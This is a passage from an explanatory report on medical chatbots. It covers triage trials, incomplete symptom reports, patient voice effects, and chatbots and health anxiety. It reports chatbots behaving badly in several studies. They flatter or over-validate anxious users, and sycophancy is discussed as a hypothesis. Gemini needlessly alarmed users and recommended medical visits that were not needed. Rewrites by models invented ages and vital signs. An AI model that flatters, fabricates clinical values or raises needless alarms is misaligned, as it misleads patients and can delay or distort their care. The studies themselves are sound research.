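| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% |

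The chatbots did not help people choose a level of care. About 43% of all answers were right, no chatbot group differed significantly from the control group, and all groups tended to underestimate the urgency. Chatbot users were worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming at least one were 1.76 times as high, though it still succeeded less than half the time.

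Even on their own, the models were not very good at choosing a level of care. A participant who passed on every fact and followed the advice exactly would still have been wrong nearly half the time. The gap between the models alone and the participants using them was much larger for naming conditions. This may be partly due to the scoring, which required only one match and so favoured long lists. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and a chatbot asked for every relevant condition would probably name more.

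### Where the right answer got lost

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition 95% of the time when they were given the full scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants themselves then named a relevant condition 34.5% of the time or less. This second drop was larger, and it happened after the chatbot had already given a correct suggestion.

To explain the first drop, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants added symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, but the other nine did not. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

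A doctor would have asked about all three. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older outpatient study by Hampton and colleagues that shows how much such questions contribute to diagnosis. In 66 of 80 new patients, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted.

In another pair of conversations, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one added that the headache had come on suddenly, which is typical of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o sent that person to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency because the messages were so similar. But a doctor would ask at once about the missing fact. Even without a sudden onset, a severe headache with a stiff neck is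 alarming because it can be a sign of meningitis.

The chatbots also made mistakes that had little to do with missing facts. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. Two others wrote mainly about a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line.

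The second drop came from participants struggling to choose among the suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were relevant. Of the conditions that participants named afterwards, 39% were relevant, so picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have worked almost as well. Some participants judged the advice by how it sounded, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". This fits the finding from interviews in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that people let such tools gather and analyse information but make the final decision themselves.

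It is debatable who is at fault. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji attributes the failures to both users and models. In *AI medical chatbots*, family doctor Helen Salisbury (2026) objects to the researchers' talk of humans failing, because patients don't know which symptoms are important and sorting them is part of a doctor's skill. She also blames the chatbots for underestimating urgency, although the trial reports that the participants did this. Her objection is fair, at least for the first drop. Patients have always left things out, so a system that takes a history has to ask about what they haven't mentioned.

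### Would a current chatbot do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now badly out of date. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with models from 2026. In August 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* still relied on the trial for evidence about how patients fare with chatbots.

The 2024 models already recognised nearly all the conditions, so more medical knowledge would not help much with naming them. To improve on those models, a newer chatbot would have to ask better questions and give clearer answers. There are some signs of better questioning. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let 2026 models reply in prose, more than a third of the answers included a question for the patient. Clear answers may be harder to achieve. In an example from *CARE-Bench*, a user writes only "I feel dizzy"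 and ChatGPT-5.5 replies with a mix of self-care tips, advice on urgent care and questions. The content is relevant, but it could lead a frightened reader to almost any course of action.

The participants were also not ill. They were paid £2.25 to work through scenarios written by somebody else, so they could not check how the pain felt when the chatbot asked. Real patients can, and they have more reason to answer carefully. But they may also be in pain or panicking, so the gap could be smaller or larger in real life than in the trial.

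Simulating the participants does not solve this problem. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in the same ten scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. Exam questions were no better at predicting people's results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition that fewer than 20% of its users identified.

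### People write less to a machine

Patients may also tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor. Moritz Reis, Wilfried Kunde and colleagues tested this in *Reduced Symptom Reporting Quality During Human-Chatbot Versus Human-Physician Interactions* (*Nature Health*, 2026). According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), the researchers asked 500 people to write symptom reports for an unusual headache and a flu-like illness, and led them to believe that either a chatbot or a doctor would read the reports.

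Participants' symptom reports to a supposed chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency than their reports to a supposed doctor. They were also shorter, averaging 229 characters compared with 256. Quality also fell among participants who had the symptoms at the time, so role-play alone does not explain the effect.

A difference of 27 characters is only about five words, but that is enough to include a detail like "it came on suddenly". The researchers suspect that people doubt a machine's diagnostic ability, worry about privacy or expect the machine to overlook what is particular about their case. They suggest showing users an example of a good description and programming chatbots to ask for missing details. The comparison was between written reports, so it doesn't show how much of the difference a few good questions would remove.

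### The same facts in a different voice

A complete account can also mislead a model if it doesn't sound like a medical record. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, July 2026) took 1,000 cases from US medical licensing questions and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retell each in three voices. The clinical voice resembled a doctor's notes, the socioeconomic voice described the symptoms alongside money and work troubles, and the cultural voice drew on family, tradition and bodily metaphors. A second automated check confirmed that each retelling kept the original facts, and three physicians found no missing or altered facts in a sample of 100.

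The team tested 12 open models, all small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Average accuracy was 63.5% with the clinical voice, 54.6% with the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% with the cultural one. On average, the two patient voices led to about 26% more wrong answers than the clinical voice, and every model did worse with both.

One case concerned Pick's disease, a form of dementia that changes behaviour and language. The clinical version described a patient without hallucinations, and eight of 11 models got the diagnosis right. In the cultural version, the patient said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," and eight of the 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, in which hallucinations are typical.

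Singh and colleagues call this "narrative anchoring", although it concerns how a patient tells the story rather than which evidence comes first. They can't yet prove that the voice itself causes the errors. The patient voices were more than twice as long as the clinical one, used the first person, and were generated with a setting that makes a model's wording more variable. Length did not explain the gap, and leaving out the patient's exact age explained only a little of it. In 84 socioeconomic retellings, the generator had pasted in the whole original case after the patient's story, and the models still lost 6.8 points. The voices are also synthetic, so the results may not apply to any real community.

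Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. Having the same model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical case, then answer from the rewrite alone, worked better. Among the 11 models that could do this, it halved the gap. It raised accuracy on the patient voices by 3.9 points and lowered it on the clinical voice by 1.2 points.

However, the rewrites contained invented details. About a third of those based on patient voices gave an age the patient had not stated, typically off by eight years. Between 20% and 30%, depending on the voice, included a made-up vital sign, laboratory value or dose. In triage, an invented normal pulse could be dangerous. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the patient's own words in front of the clinician and limiting the rewrite to values in the original.

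The remedy also cannot supply a symptom the patient never mentioned, which was the more common problem in the Bean trial. Among the models tested, bigger ones were more accurate overall, but the gap was no smaller. The largest was well behind the best models of 2026, so it is unclear how much a current consumer chatbot would gain from the remedy.

### Do people end up seeking the right care?

Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *From Advice to Action*, a study of 1,470 adults who used the conventional symptom checker Ada through the app of a private hospital network in Portugal. Ada asks structured questions, so its users do not have to decide what to mention. Before using it, only 29.8% of the patients whose cases could be compared planned to seek an appropriate kind of care. Afterward, 64.4% received it, according to three senior physicians who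 read the visit notes without seeing Ada's advice.

But most of the improvement came after people had read the advice. Right after they read it, the share with appropriate plans had risen only from 30.0% to 35.3%. The app then showed buttons for booking a consultation. Slightly more people planned to see a specialist after the assessment than before it, yet far fewer actually saw one, and many more went to primary care. The booking options, or which appointments were available, may therefore explain more of the improvement than Ada's advice does. The study had no control group, so it cannot separate these explanations.

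The 64.4% figure also leaves out emergency visits and people who stayed at home, who had no visit notes to review. Wrong reassurance would do the most harm to the people who stayed at home. Clinicians could rate the follow-up of 29 patients who had planned an emergency visit but chose less urgent care after the assessment, and they judged that 27 had rightly avoided the emergency department. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. Across the whole group, emergency visits were more common than planned (21.2% against 13.4%).

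The study has ties to the maker, Ada Health, which describes the first author, Fabienne Cotte, as one of its clinical studies advisers. The registry entry for Ada Health's *ESSENCE Study* lists industry as one type of funder, while the article names Germany's research ministry as a funder.

Other studies mostly record what people intend to do. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* describes 158,000 consultations with the symptom checker Buoy, after which 32% of users planned less urgent care than before and 4% planned more urgent care. Nobody checked whether the advice was safe, so these changes could mean fewer wasted visits or more missed illness. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of chatbot research, also found that the evidence on following chatbots' advice is largely about intentions.

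Chatbots may also prompt people to seek care. In interviews for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, people who tended to put off seeing a doctor said they were more likely to go when AI told them a problem might need professional attention. These accounts are self-reported, but they help balance the surveys of skipped visits, which count only the people whom a chatbot kept away.

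Whether a chatbot is worth using also depends on how well people manage without one. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found that laypeople chose the right level of care in 47–62% of cases, LLMs in 58–76% and symptom checkers in 12–90%. They don't recommend for or against such tools in general. The LLMs' modest lead is an upper limit on what they could add for an average user, and the Bean trial suggests that much of this lead can disappear when people talk to the chatbot.

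### One man's lawsuit

The Florida man's lawsuit against OpenAI over his pulmonary embolism is an example of the harm that critics fear. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) and Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026) both report his allegations, which are not established facts.

If the chat records support him, they would show that a chatbot's reassurance can contribute to a dangerous delay. They could also show whether he left out a symptom, ChatGPT failed to ask about one, or it had the facts and still gave bad advice. They could not show how often this happens, or prove that he would have gone to a doctor sooner without ChatGPT.

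TechRadar's *ChatGPT may have helped save a man having a stroke* reports the opposite outcome, with a family crediting the chatbot with stopping them from letting the father sleep through his symptoms. The news covers dramatic rescues and near-deaths, but rarely people whom a chatbot correctly told to stay at home with a cold, so a count of such stories would be weak evidence of whether chatbots delay care more often than they speed it up.

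## Can a medical chatbot make health anxiety worse?

A chatbot can probably make health anxiety worse in some people, but nobody seems to have measured this. The suspicion comes from a psychological account of why health anxiety persists and from older research on people who look up their symptoms online. In tests, chatbots often give the sort of answer that, according to this account, helps keep health anxiety going. But some anxious people say that a chatbot calmed them, and one of them kept records for three years.

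### Why the worry comes back

The woman with two clear heart examinations illustrates the cognitive-behavioural account. She notices a tightness in her chest, as many people do now and then, and reads it as a sign of a blocked artery that the cardiologists missed. The thought frightens her, and fear can tighten the chest and speed up the heart, which seems to confirm her fear. So she takes her pulse, looks up her symptoms or asks somebody whether she is all right. The answer brings relief, but after an hour or a day she begins to wonder whether she described the feeling properly or the doctors ran the right test, and she asks again.

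Psychologists call this reassurance seeking. *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction* (Wang, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, brings together the main explanations of why it backfires. Paul Salkovskis argued in 1991 that the things people do to feel safe can stop them from finding out that their fears are wrong. When the woman's heart does not fail, she credits the reassurance and never learns that the tightness would have passed anyway, or that she already knew enough to cope with it. Some people also find doubt about their health very hard to live with, and no honest answer can remove all of it. The same answer tends to bring less relief each time, so she needs to hear it more often.

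Much of this research concerns obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to repeat acts that bring relief. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* applies Salkovskis's model to OCD and treats seeking reassurance as one of these acts. Treatment results support this account well. In exposure and response prevention, patients face what they fear without checking or asking for reassurance, and learn that the disaster they feared does not happen. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, cite meta-analyses that found large benefits from this treatment, and add that symptoms often worsen when relatives keep answering a patient's questions. These findings do not prove every step of the account, since a treatment can work for reasons other than those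 its inventors proposed.

Reassurance is harmless for most people. Someone who asks a chatbot once, believes the answer and gets on with the day doesn't have a problem with health anxiety that the chatbot could make worse.

### One message, two harmful replies

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her chest feels tight again, that two cardiologists have found nothing wrong this year, and that she is afraid they missed something.

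A cautious chatbot might reply that normal results cannot completely rule out heart disease, that arteries sometimes go into spasm between tests, and that she should watch for pain in her jaw or left arm and see a doctor if she is worried. Each statement is defensible, but together they suggest that her fear may be justified, introduce a new illness and give her two more places to look for symptoms. Anybody who pays close attention to their jaw for an hour will probably feel something there, and that could lead her to look for a third cardiologist by Wednesday.

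A comforting chatbot might reply that two clear examinations make heart disease very unlikely and that she can stop worrying. She goes to sleep. On Wednesday she asks whether the tests could have missed a small blockage, and the chatbot explains why that is unlikely. On Thursday she rephrases the question and asks again. Every reply is accurate, but after a month she cannot fall asleep without reading one.

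Both chatbots over-validate her anxiety, but in opposite ways. A developer who trains a model to be less alarming could easily replace one fault with the other.

A husband could give the same replies, but he would probably lose patience by the third night, which would limit the questions. Zaboski and colleagues in Yale's psychiatry department suspect that chatbots have a stronger effect than relatives. A chatbot answers at once, shows little hesitation, addresses the person's exact fear, and will rephrase its answer as often as the person likes. They also worry about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. If someone asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle, a sycophantic chatbot may treat unlikely routes of infection as serious possibilities.

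Zaboski and colleagues present these as hypotheses. They write that no study has yet tested whether a chatbot's reassurance weakens the learning that exposure treatment depends on. They also point out that companies keep changing their models, so two patients who use the same product in the same month may find that it behaves quite differently.

### What earlier research on symptom searching established

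People looked up their symptoms long before they could ask a chatbot. Cyberchondria is repeated online searching about health that leaves a person more anxious. Researchers have standard questionnaires for the anxiety and for the searching:

- The Health Anxiety Inventory asks how much people worry about their health, how closely they notice bodily sensations and how terrible they think a serious illness would be.
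- The Whiteley Index, which dates from the 1960s, covers fear of disease, the conviction of having one and preoccupation with the body.
- The Cyberchondria Severity Scale asks whether online searching interrupts other activities, causes distress and sends people to doctors for reassurance.

The cyberchondria scale is about searching the internet, so researchers would have to reword it to study chatbots.

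Health anxiety and symptom searching are clearly linked. *Position* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025), a paper on over-cautious chatbots, summarises several studies of the link. In one, by Wetzel and colleagues, more than half of symptom-checker app users scored above the Whiteley Index's cut-off for clinically relevant health anxiety. In another, Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues found that people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. A future chatbot study that averaged over all users could therefore show no harm, or even a benefit, while the anxious minority got steadily worse.

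It is much harder to tell whether searching causes the anxiety. Worried people have more reason to search, so a survey would show a link even if searching didn't make them more anxious. Feeling worse straight after a search is better evidence, but the person may already have been getting more frightened and searched because of that.

Evidence from treatment is also inconclusive. *Googling and health anxiety in older age* describes a patient called Evie who had cognitive behavioural therapy for health anxiety. Her searching fell two or three sessions before her anxiety score did, which fits the idea that searching had kept the anxiety going. But the therapy could have reduced both, and the paper treats the timing as weak evidence from one person. Most likely, anxiety prompts searches, which then add to the anxiety.

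A chatbot can improve on a search engine only if it takes the person's circumstances into account. Guo and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Wong and colleagues tested Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, which write answers from search results. When users asked about the complications of medical procedures, at most 5% of the answers mentioned how rare the complications were. The tools also tended to follow the slant of the question, so someone who asked why something was dangerous got sources that supported that view.

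### Chatbots that raise false alarms

Guo and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary chatbots alarm people about tiny risks. Two team members who have or have had OCD wrote 21 questions based on their own real or imagined worries. In August 2025, the team entered the questions into the public versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and a large model from the Chinese Qwen family. One of the question writers then labelled the answers using 11 tags, without being told which chatbot had written each one. For six of those tags, the table shows how many of each chatbot's 21 answers received the tag.

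| Tag | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests an unnecessary medical visit | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Advises watching for symptoms | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Emphasises the worst case | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Acknowledges that the risk is low | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Offers help with anxiety | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives direct reassurance | 5 | 11 | 12 |

The other five tags covered mentioning anxiety as a possible cause, dwelling on "what if" thoughts, "better safe than sorry" advice, balanced answers, and refusals.

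In one question, doctors had checked the user's chest pain more than 20 times, found it harmless and advised against seeking more reassurance. Gemini replied that it was not a medical professional and that the user should see a provider if worried. GPT-5 advised against going to the emergency department and suggested ways to manage the anxiety, but also recommended seeing a cardiologist. In another question, a dog had passed close to the user, who was not sure whether it had touched them. Gemini told the user to treat any skin that saliva might have touched and to contact medical authorities about rabies.

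A chatbot may over-triage a sore throat to allow for missing information. Missing information does not explain Gemini's response to the chest pain, because the user had supplied the history that made another visit pointless.

The team scored direct reassurance as neutral because it soothes people at first but may slow their recovery. In the cognitive-behavioural account, reassurance is part of what keeps health anxiety going. GPT-5 and Qwen raised fewer false alarms than Gemini, but they gave direct reassurance more than twice as often.

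The test has serious limits, most of which the team acknowledges. A second person labelled ten of the answers, and the two raters agreed little better than chance on whether an answer encouraged symptom checking, so those counts are unreliable. They agreed completely on which answers recommended unnecessary visits, but only one of the ten did. The gap between Gemini's 11 and Qwen's none is still too large to be due to chance. All three models are more than a year old, and newer versions may behave differently. The questions also described only tiny risks, so a chatbot that told everyone not to worry would have done very well.

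Guo and colleagues address the objection that erring on the side of caution protects more people than it harms. They reply that excessive caution can also cause physical harm, for example through unnecessary tests. They add that a message's wording often reveals that the writer is anxious, so a model could adapt to that person without becoming careless with everyone else. This argument is convincing for the patient with 20 examinations but less so for someone who mentions only a tight chest, since an anxious person can also be having a heart attack.

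### Chatbots that reassure too readily

Wang's thesis tested for the opposite fault, answers that might feed reassurance seeking. Wang collected about 1,900 posts from Reddit forums on subjects such as anxiety and relationships, and used GPT-5.4 to find the 959 in which people sought reassurance. The model's labels agreed well with those of three people who labelled a sample of 100. Wang turned 360 of the posts into prompts, a third of them about health or safety and the rest about decisions, relationships and self-worth. Four models each answered every prompt once. Wang then used GPT-5.4 to check each answer for eight behaviours, four that might feed reassurance seeking and four that might interrupt it.

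| Behaviour | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *May feed the cycle* | | | | |
| Offers too much certainty | 82% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| Decides for the user | 78% | 61% | 99% | 93% |
| Invites further discussion | 91% | 69% | 3% | 1% |
| Endorses the fearful belief | 23% | 35% | 46% | 32% |
| *May interrupt the cycle* | | | | |
| Admits uncertainty or limits | 53% | 38% | 17% | 24% |
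| Helps the user reason | 51% | 46% | 26% | 34% |
| Points out the reassurance seeking | 20% | 38% | 19% | 23% |
| Turns to coping with the distress | 51% | 29% | 56% | 52% |

All four models usually gave people the certainty they asked for. Qwen and Gemma tended to give a firm answer and stop. GPT-5.4 and Claude hedged more but usually offered to keep talking, which an anxious person may find hard to refuse.

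GPT-5.4 mixed good and bad advice in one answer to a 21-year-old who was terrified of ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The user asked for reassurance that thinking about ALS could not cause it. GPT-5.4 said that it could not, explained that reassurance helps for a moment before health anxiety "comes back and asks for more", and suggested a single medical check and slow breathing. It then offered to go through the frightening symptoms to see whether they fitted anxiety better than ALS. A therapist would probably approve of everything except that offer, which starts another round of reassurance.

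However, the judge marked the statement that worrying cannot cause ALS as excessive certainty, although the statement is correct. If it often made this mistake, the percentages exaggerate the problem. Nobody compared its ratings with human ratings, and the judge was also one of the four models tested. The thesis gives no separate results for health questions, but a third of the prompts were about health and safety. All four models turned to coping more often on those prompts than on the others, so the overall figures may make them look slightly worse on health than they are.

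The same answer can score well in one of these studies and badly in the other. For example, "Your risk of rabies is zero, so don't worry" would score well in Guo and colleagues' study but count as too certain in Wang's. A developer who used only one of the tests could therefore improve a chatbot's score while making it worse for anxious people.

### A newer model that gave more advice

More capable models do not automatically handle anxious people better. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 49 models on emotional support in short conversations with a simulated user. One of their scales, "advice restraint", measures from 1 to 10 whether a model holds back unrequested advice. The average on this scale fell by 2.44 points from GPT-4.1 to its successor GPT-5, although the overall score for emotional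 support hardly changed.

GPT-5 also offered unsolicited advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1. The later GPT-5.4 recovered most of the drop in restraint.

Unwanted advice can worsen health anxiety by giving the person more facts to check. In one scenario, a teacher waiting for an appointment about a lump near the collarbone cannot stop touching it and writes to the chatbot at midnight. When Huang and colleagues ran this scenario with a deliberately cold test model, the simulated teacher complained that "facts are somehow turning into gasoline". But the teacher then asked for reassurance that most stories like this one do not end in a nightmare, and a chatbot can score well by comforting the teacher every night. They also found that GPT-5 became restrained again when they instructed it to reflect and validate feelings instead of advising. That may suit someone who is grieving, but it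 could easily become over-validation for someone with health anxiety.

The scores depend on the judge, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6. With two other models as judges, the measured improvement from that instruction was less than half as large. The models under test were also told to respond as a friend would, which a chatbot answering a medical question normally is not.

### Case reports and the missing trial

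Clinicians have begun to describe patients who seek reassurance from chatbots. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes "Hailey", a woman in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. She started using ChatGPT for work emails in 2024. Within two years she was asking it whether a new partner was losing interest and whether a graduate school should have replied by now. She felt more confident in the moment but trusted her own judgement less and less. She knew that chatbots tend to flatter, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers, then asked whether it was "just saying that".

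Hailey's questions closely follow the reassurance cycle, but they were not about illness. Armstrong relied on what the patient said and on observation during therapy, without standardised measures, and says the case cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change. Wang cites Grace Barkhuff's "Reassurance robots", a study of an online OCD community whose members describe chatbots becoming part of their compulsive routines. Such reports from patients and therapists, like those in the press, show that the pattern occurs but not how common it is.

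*The comfort paradox in emotional AI* argues that getting comfort on demand teaches people that they cannot bear discomfort. The claim is plausible but needs testing.

No trial seems to have compared changes in health anxiety between people who used a general chatbot for their symptoms and people who did not, and no study seems to have followed users' health anxiety over time. The closest longitudinal evidence is about adolescents' general mental health. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study in China in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This result better supports the idea that anxious people are drawn to chatbots than the idea that chatbots make them anxious. But the study did not measure fear of illness, and a link that is absent among adolescents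 as a whole could still exist among the few with severe health anxiety.

More trials have tested chatbots built to help with mental health, with mixed results. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* combined 18 studies in adolescents and young adults and found a modest reduction in anxiety, about a third of a standard deviation. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined eight studies with 1,161 participants and found practically no reduction in anxiety. In a third meta-analysis, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, programs that followed fixed rules did slightly better than AI-based ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

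These trials make it unlikely that talking to a machine is bad for anxious people in general. But they are weak evidence about the effects of a medical chatbot, because a therapy program sets exercises designed to reduce anxiety, whereas a general chatbot answers whatever the person asks, even when they ask the same question repeatedly.

### Three years of panic attacks

The most detailed evidence that a general chatbot can help comes from one man's experience. *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) examines how its first author, Pan, who has panic disorder, used ChatGPT between May 2023 and July 2026. Panic disorder causes sudden attacks of intense fear with a racing heart, breathlessness or chest pain that can feel like a heart attack. Pan reconstructed 43 episodes from chats, diaries, health records and conversations with people close to him. He had used ChatGPT in 31 of them.

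Some reassurance had a lasting benefit. In one episode his hands and feet went numb and he feared a stroke. ChatGPT explained that fast breathing lowers carbon dioxide in the blood, which can cause tingling on both sides of the body. He was calmer when the sensation returned, and does not recall it troubling him after autumn 2025. He also felt less caught up in comparing his body with lists of diseases than when he used search engines, and he called friends and family less often during attacks. His full panic attacks became much rarer.

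The explanation seems to have worked because it changed how he interpreted the sensation, and that interpretation is the step in the cycle where the fear begins. Telling him he wasn't having a stroke would have answered only that night's question. A reply may help more if it gives the person something they can use without asking again.

But ChatGPT also prompted new checking. After he took a prescribed sedative during one attack, it listed serious reactions to watch for, and he began to worry about the drug just as the panic was easing. In another conversation, it told him he could stop monitoring his blood pressure if the readings stayed within a certain range for two or three days. He immediately asked whether his blood pressure was stable now. ChatGPT answered and gave him another set of criteria.

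ChatGPT sometimes tried to stop the cycle. In one episode, he repeatedly reported readings from a blood-pressure monitor. ChatGPT first reassured him about the number, then questioned why he was measuring again, and finally told him to stop. He admitted to taking more than 30 measurements in half an hour. The records do not show whether he stopped afterwards. He could assign one main purpose to 636 replies. Of these, 97 tried to interrupt checking and 114 mainly reassured him.

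It is impossible to say how much of Pan's improvement came from ChatGPT, because he also had medication, monthly counselling and supportive friends, and OpenAI changed the underlying models several times. He coded all the conversations himself, and his co-authors did not see them. His counsellor worried that ChatGPT might agree with him too readily. Pan noticed that when he gave it the kind of reflections he wrote for counselling, it often offered comfort or explanations instead of helping him examine his habits. Still, his records are good evidence that reassurance from a chatbot does not always make an anxious person worse.

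### When the frightened person is ill

Pan was in his twenties and had regular medical examinations, so ChatGPT was usually right to tell him that he was having a panic attack. The same answer could be fatal for someone with heart disease. Pan and colleagues consulted a psychiatrist, who stressed that anyone recommending this kind of support more widely should first consider age, existing illnesses and especially the risk of heart disease. ChatGPT's advice was not always safe for Pan either. During the episode when his hands went numb, it mentioned breathing into a paper bag, an old remedy that conflicts with current guidance.

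People with health anxiety can also have a real disease, and its symptoms are easier to dismiss after many false alarms. This is the strongest argument for the cautious replies that Guo and colleagues criticise, but it weakens when the needless appointments reach 20 and each one makes the next more likely.

A chatbot can often find out whether a user's symptoms have changed. A doctor who has examined the same pain many times has good reason to reassure the patient about that pain, but not about a different one. GPT-5 made this distinction when it advised the user with more than 20 examinations against an emergency visit but added a safeguard for new or severe symptoms. Even that advice has a drawback, because a person with health anxiety will look for new symptoms and may find some.

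The woman with two clear heart examinations might write that her chest tightness now comes on when she climbs stairs and goes away when she rests. This new pattern suggests angina, and she needs to see a doctor. But a chatbot with access to her months of messages about the same fear could easily mistake this one for another request for reassurance.

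## Are the chatbot's lists of possible diagnoses too long?

AMIE's lists were longer than the doctors' own, and the later entries added little. The eventual diagnosis was among the first five entries in 83 of 98 cases and among the first seven in 88. Nothing in the trial suggests that the extra entries harmed anyone, but in another experiment, chatbots recommended needless tests much more often than doctors did. A widely reported study from April 2026 concluded instead that chatbots settle on a single answer too soon.

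### Why a longer list never scores worse

A doctor uses a differential to decide what to ask, examine and test next, so a doctor who never thinks of a blood clot will not look for one.

Researchers often score differentials by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k entries. Adding an entry to the end of a list can raise this score but never lower it, and a list of every possible disease would score 100% if k were large enough. A case also gets full marks for one correct entry, even if the list misses a second disease that the patient has.

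*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), the full report of the AMIE trial, gives the number of matches for each length of list. The last column, calculated from those counts, is an upper limit because some lists may have been shorter.

| Entries counted | Cases that include the final diagnosis (of 98) | Cases gained | Extra entries per case gained |
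|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | | |
| 2 | 68 | 13 | 8 |
| 3 | 73 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 78 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 83 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 85 | 2 | 49 |
| 7 | 88 | 3 | 33 |
| 8 to 10 | 88 | 0 | no gain |

Lengthening the list from one entry to three matched the final diagnosis in 18 more cases and added up to 196 entries, or up to about 11 per additional case. Going from three to seven matched another 15 cases and added up to 392 entries, or up to about 26 per additional case. The gain from each single added entry depends on a handful of patients, so the sharp drop after the fifth entry could be chance. The matching was also slightly generous, because in eight of the 88 cases AMIE had listed something very close to the final diagnosis but not the diagnosis itself.

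Whether 26 entries are too many depends on which diagnosis they help a doctor find. A doctor would read 26 lines to catch a cancer, but not to correctly name a cold that would clear up anyway. Top-k accuracy counts the two diagnoses equally.

### Lists cut to the same length

Physicians also compared AMIE's differentials with the doctors', without knowing which was which. To hide the source, the researchers had cut the longer differential, usually AMIE's, to the length of the shorter one. The physicians rated the two equally good in 67 of 98 cases, preferred the doctor's in 18 and preferred AMIE's in 13. Because of the trimming, the comparison tests the top of AMIE's list and doesn't show whether the rest would have helped or distracted a doctor.

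The ratings of the plans for tests and treatment are more informative. AMIE's plan got the top mark for cost-effectiveness in 66 cases and the doctor's in 86. For practicality, the counts were 73 and 91. The two did almost equally well on safety (86 and 87). The lowest mark for cost-effectiveness was for a plan "utilizing too many resources at this point in the patient's care". None of AMIE's plans got that mark, but four got the second-lowest, and none of the doctors' did.

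These ratings may understate the difference, because Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each plan before the physicians saw it. Every rewritten plan had exactly two diagnostic steps, two treatment steps and two follow-up steps, each no more than 20 words long, so a plan with eight tests would have looked much more modest.

Brodeur and colleagues think that AMIE was right to consider more diagnoses, because it could not see the patient's records or examine anybody. The same lack of information would also explain its costlier plans. This explanation is reasonable. A doctor who listens to a patient's chest can often drop pneumonia from the list, and the doctors in the trial could also read AMIE's conversation. But the trial did not test the explanation by giving AMIE the records to see whether its lists became shorter.

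### From a long list to a biopsy

Suppose the chatbot puts the blood clot ninth on a list of 12 for the woman with the tight chest. Her doctor thinks a clot is very unlikely but orders the usual blood test to be safe. The result is abnormal, as it often is for other reasons, so she has a CT scan. The scan shows no clot but does show a small spot on her lung. Most such spots are harmless, but she may still need repeat scans over the next year or two, and perhaps a biopsy, which can puncture the lung.

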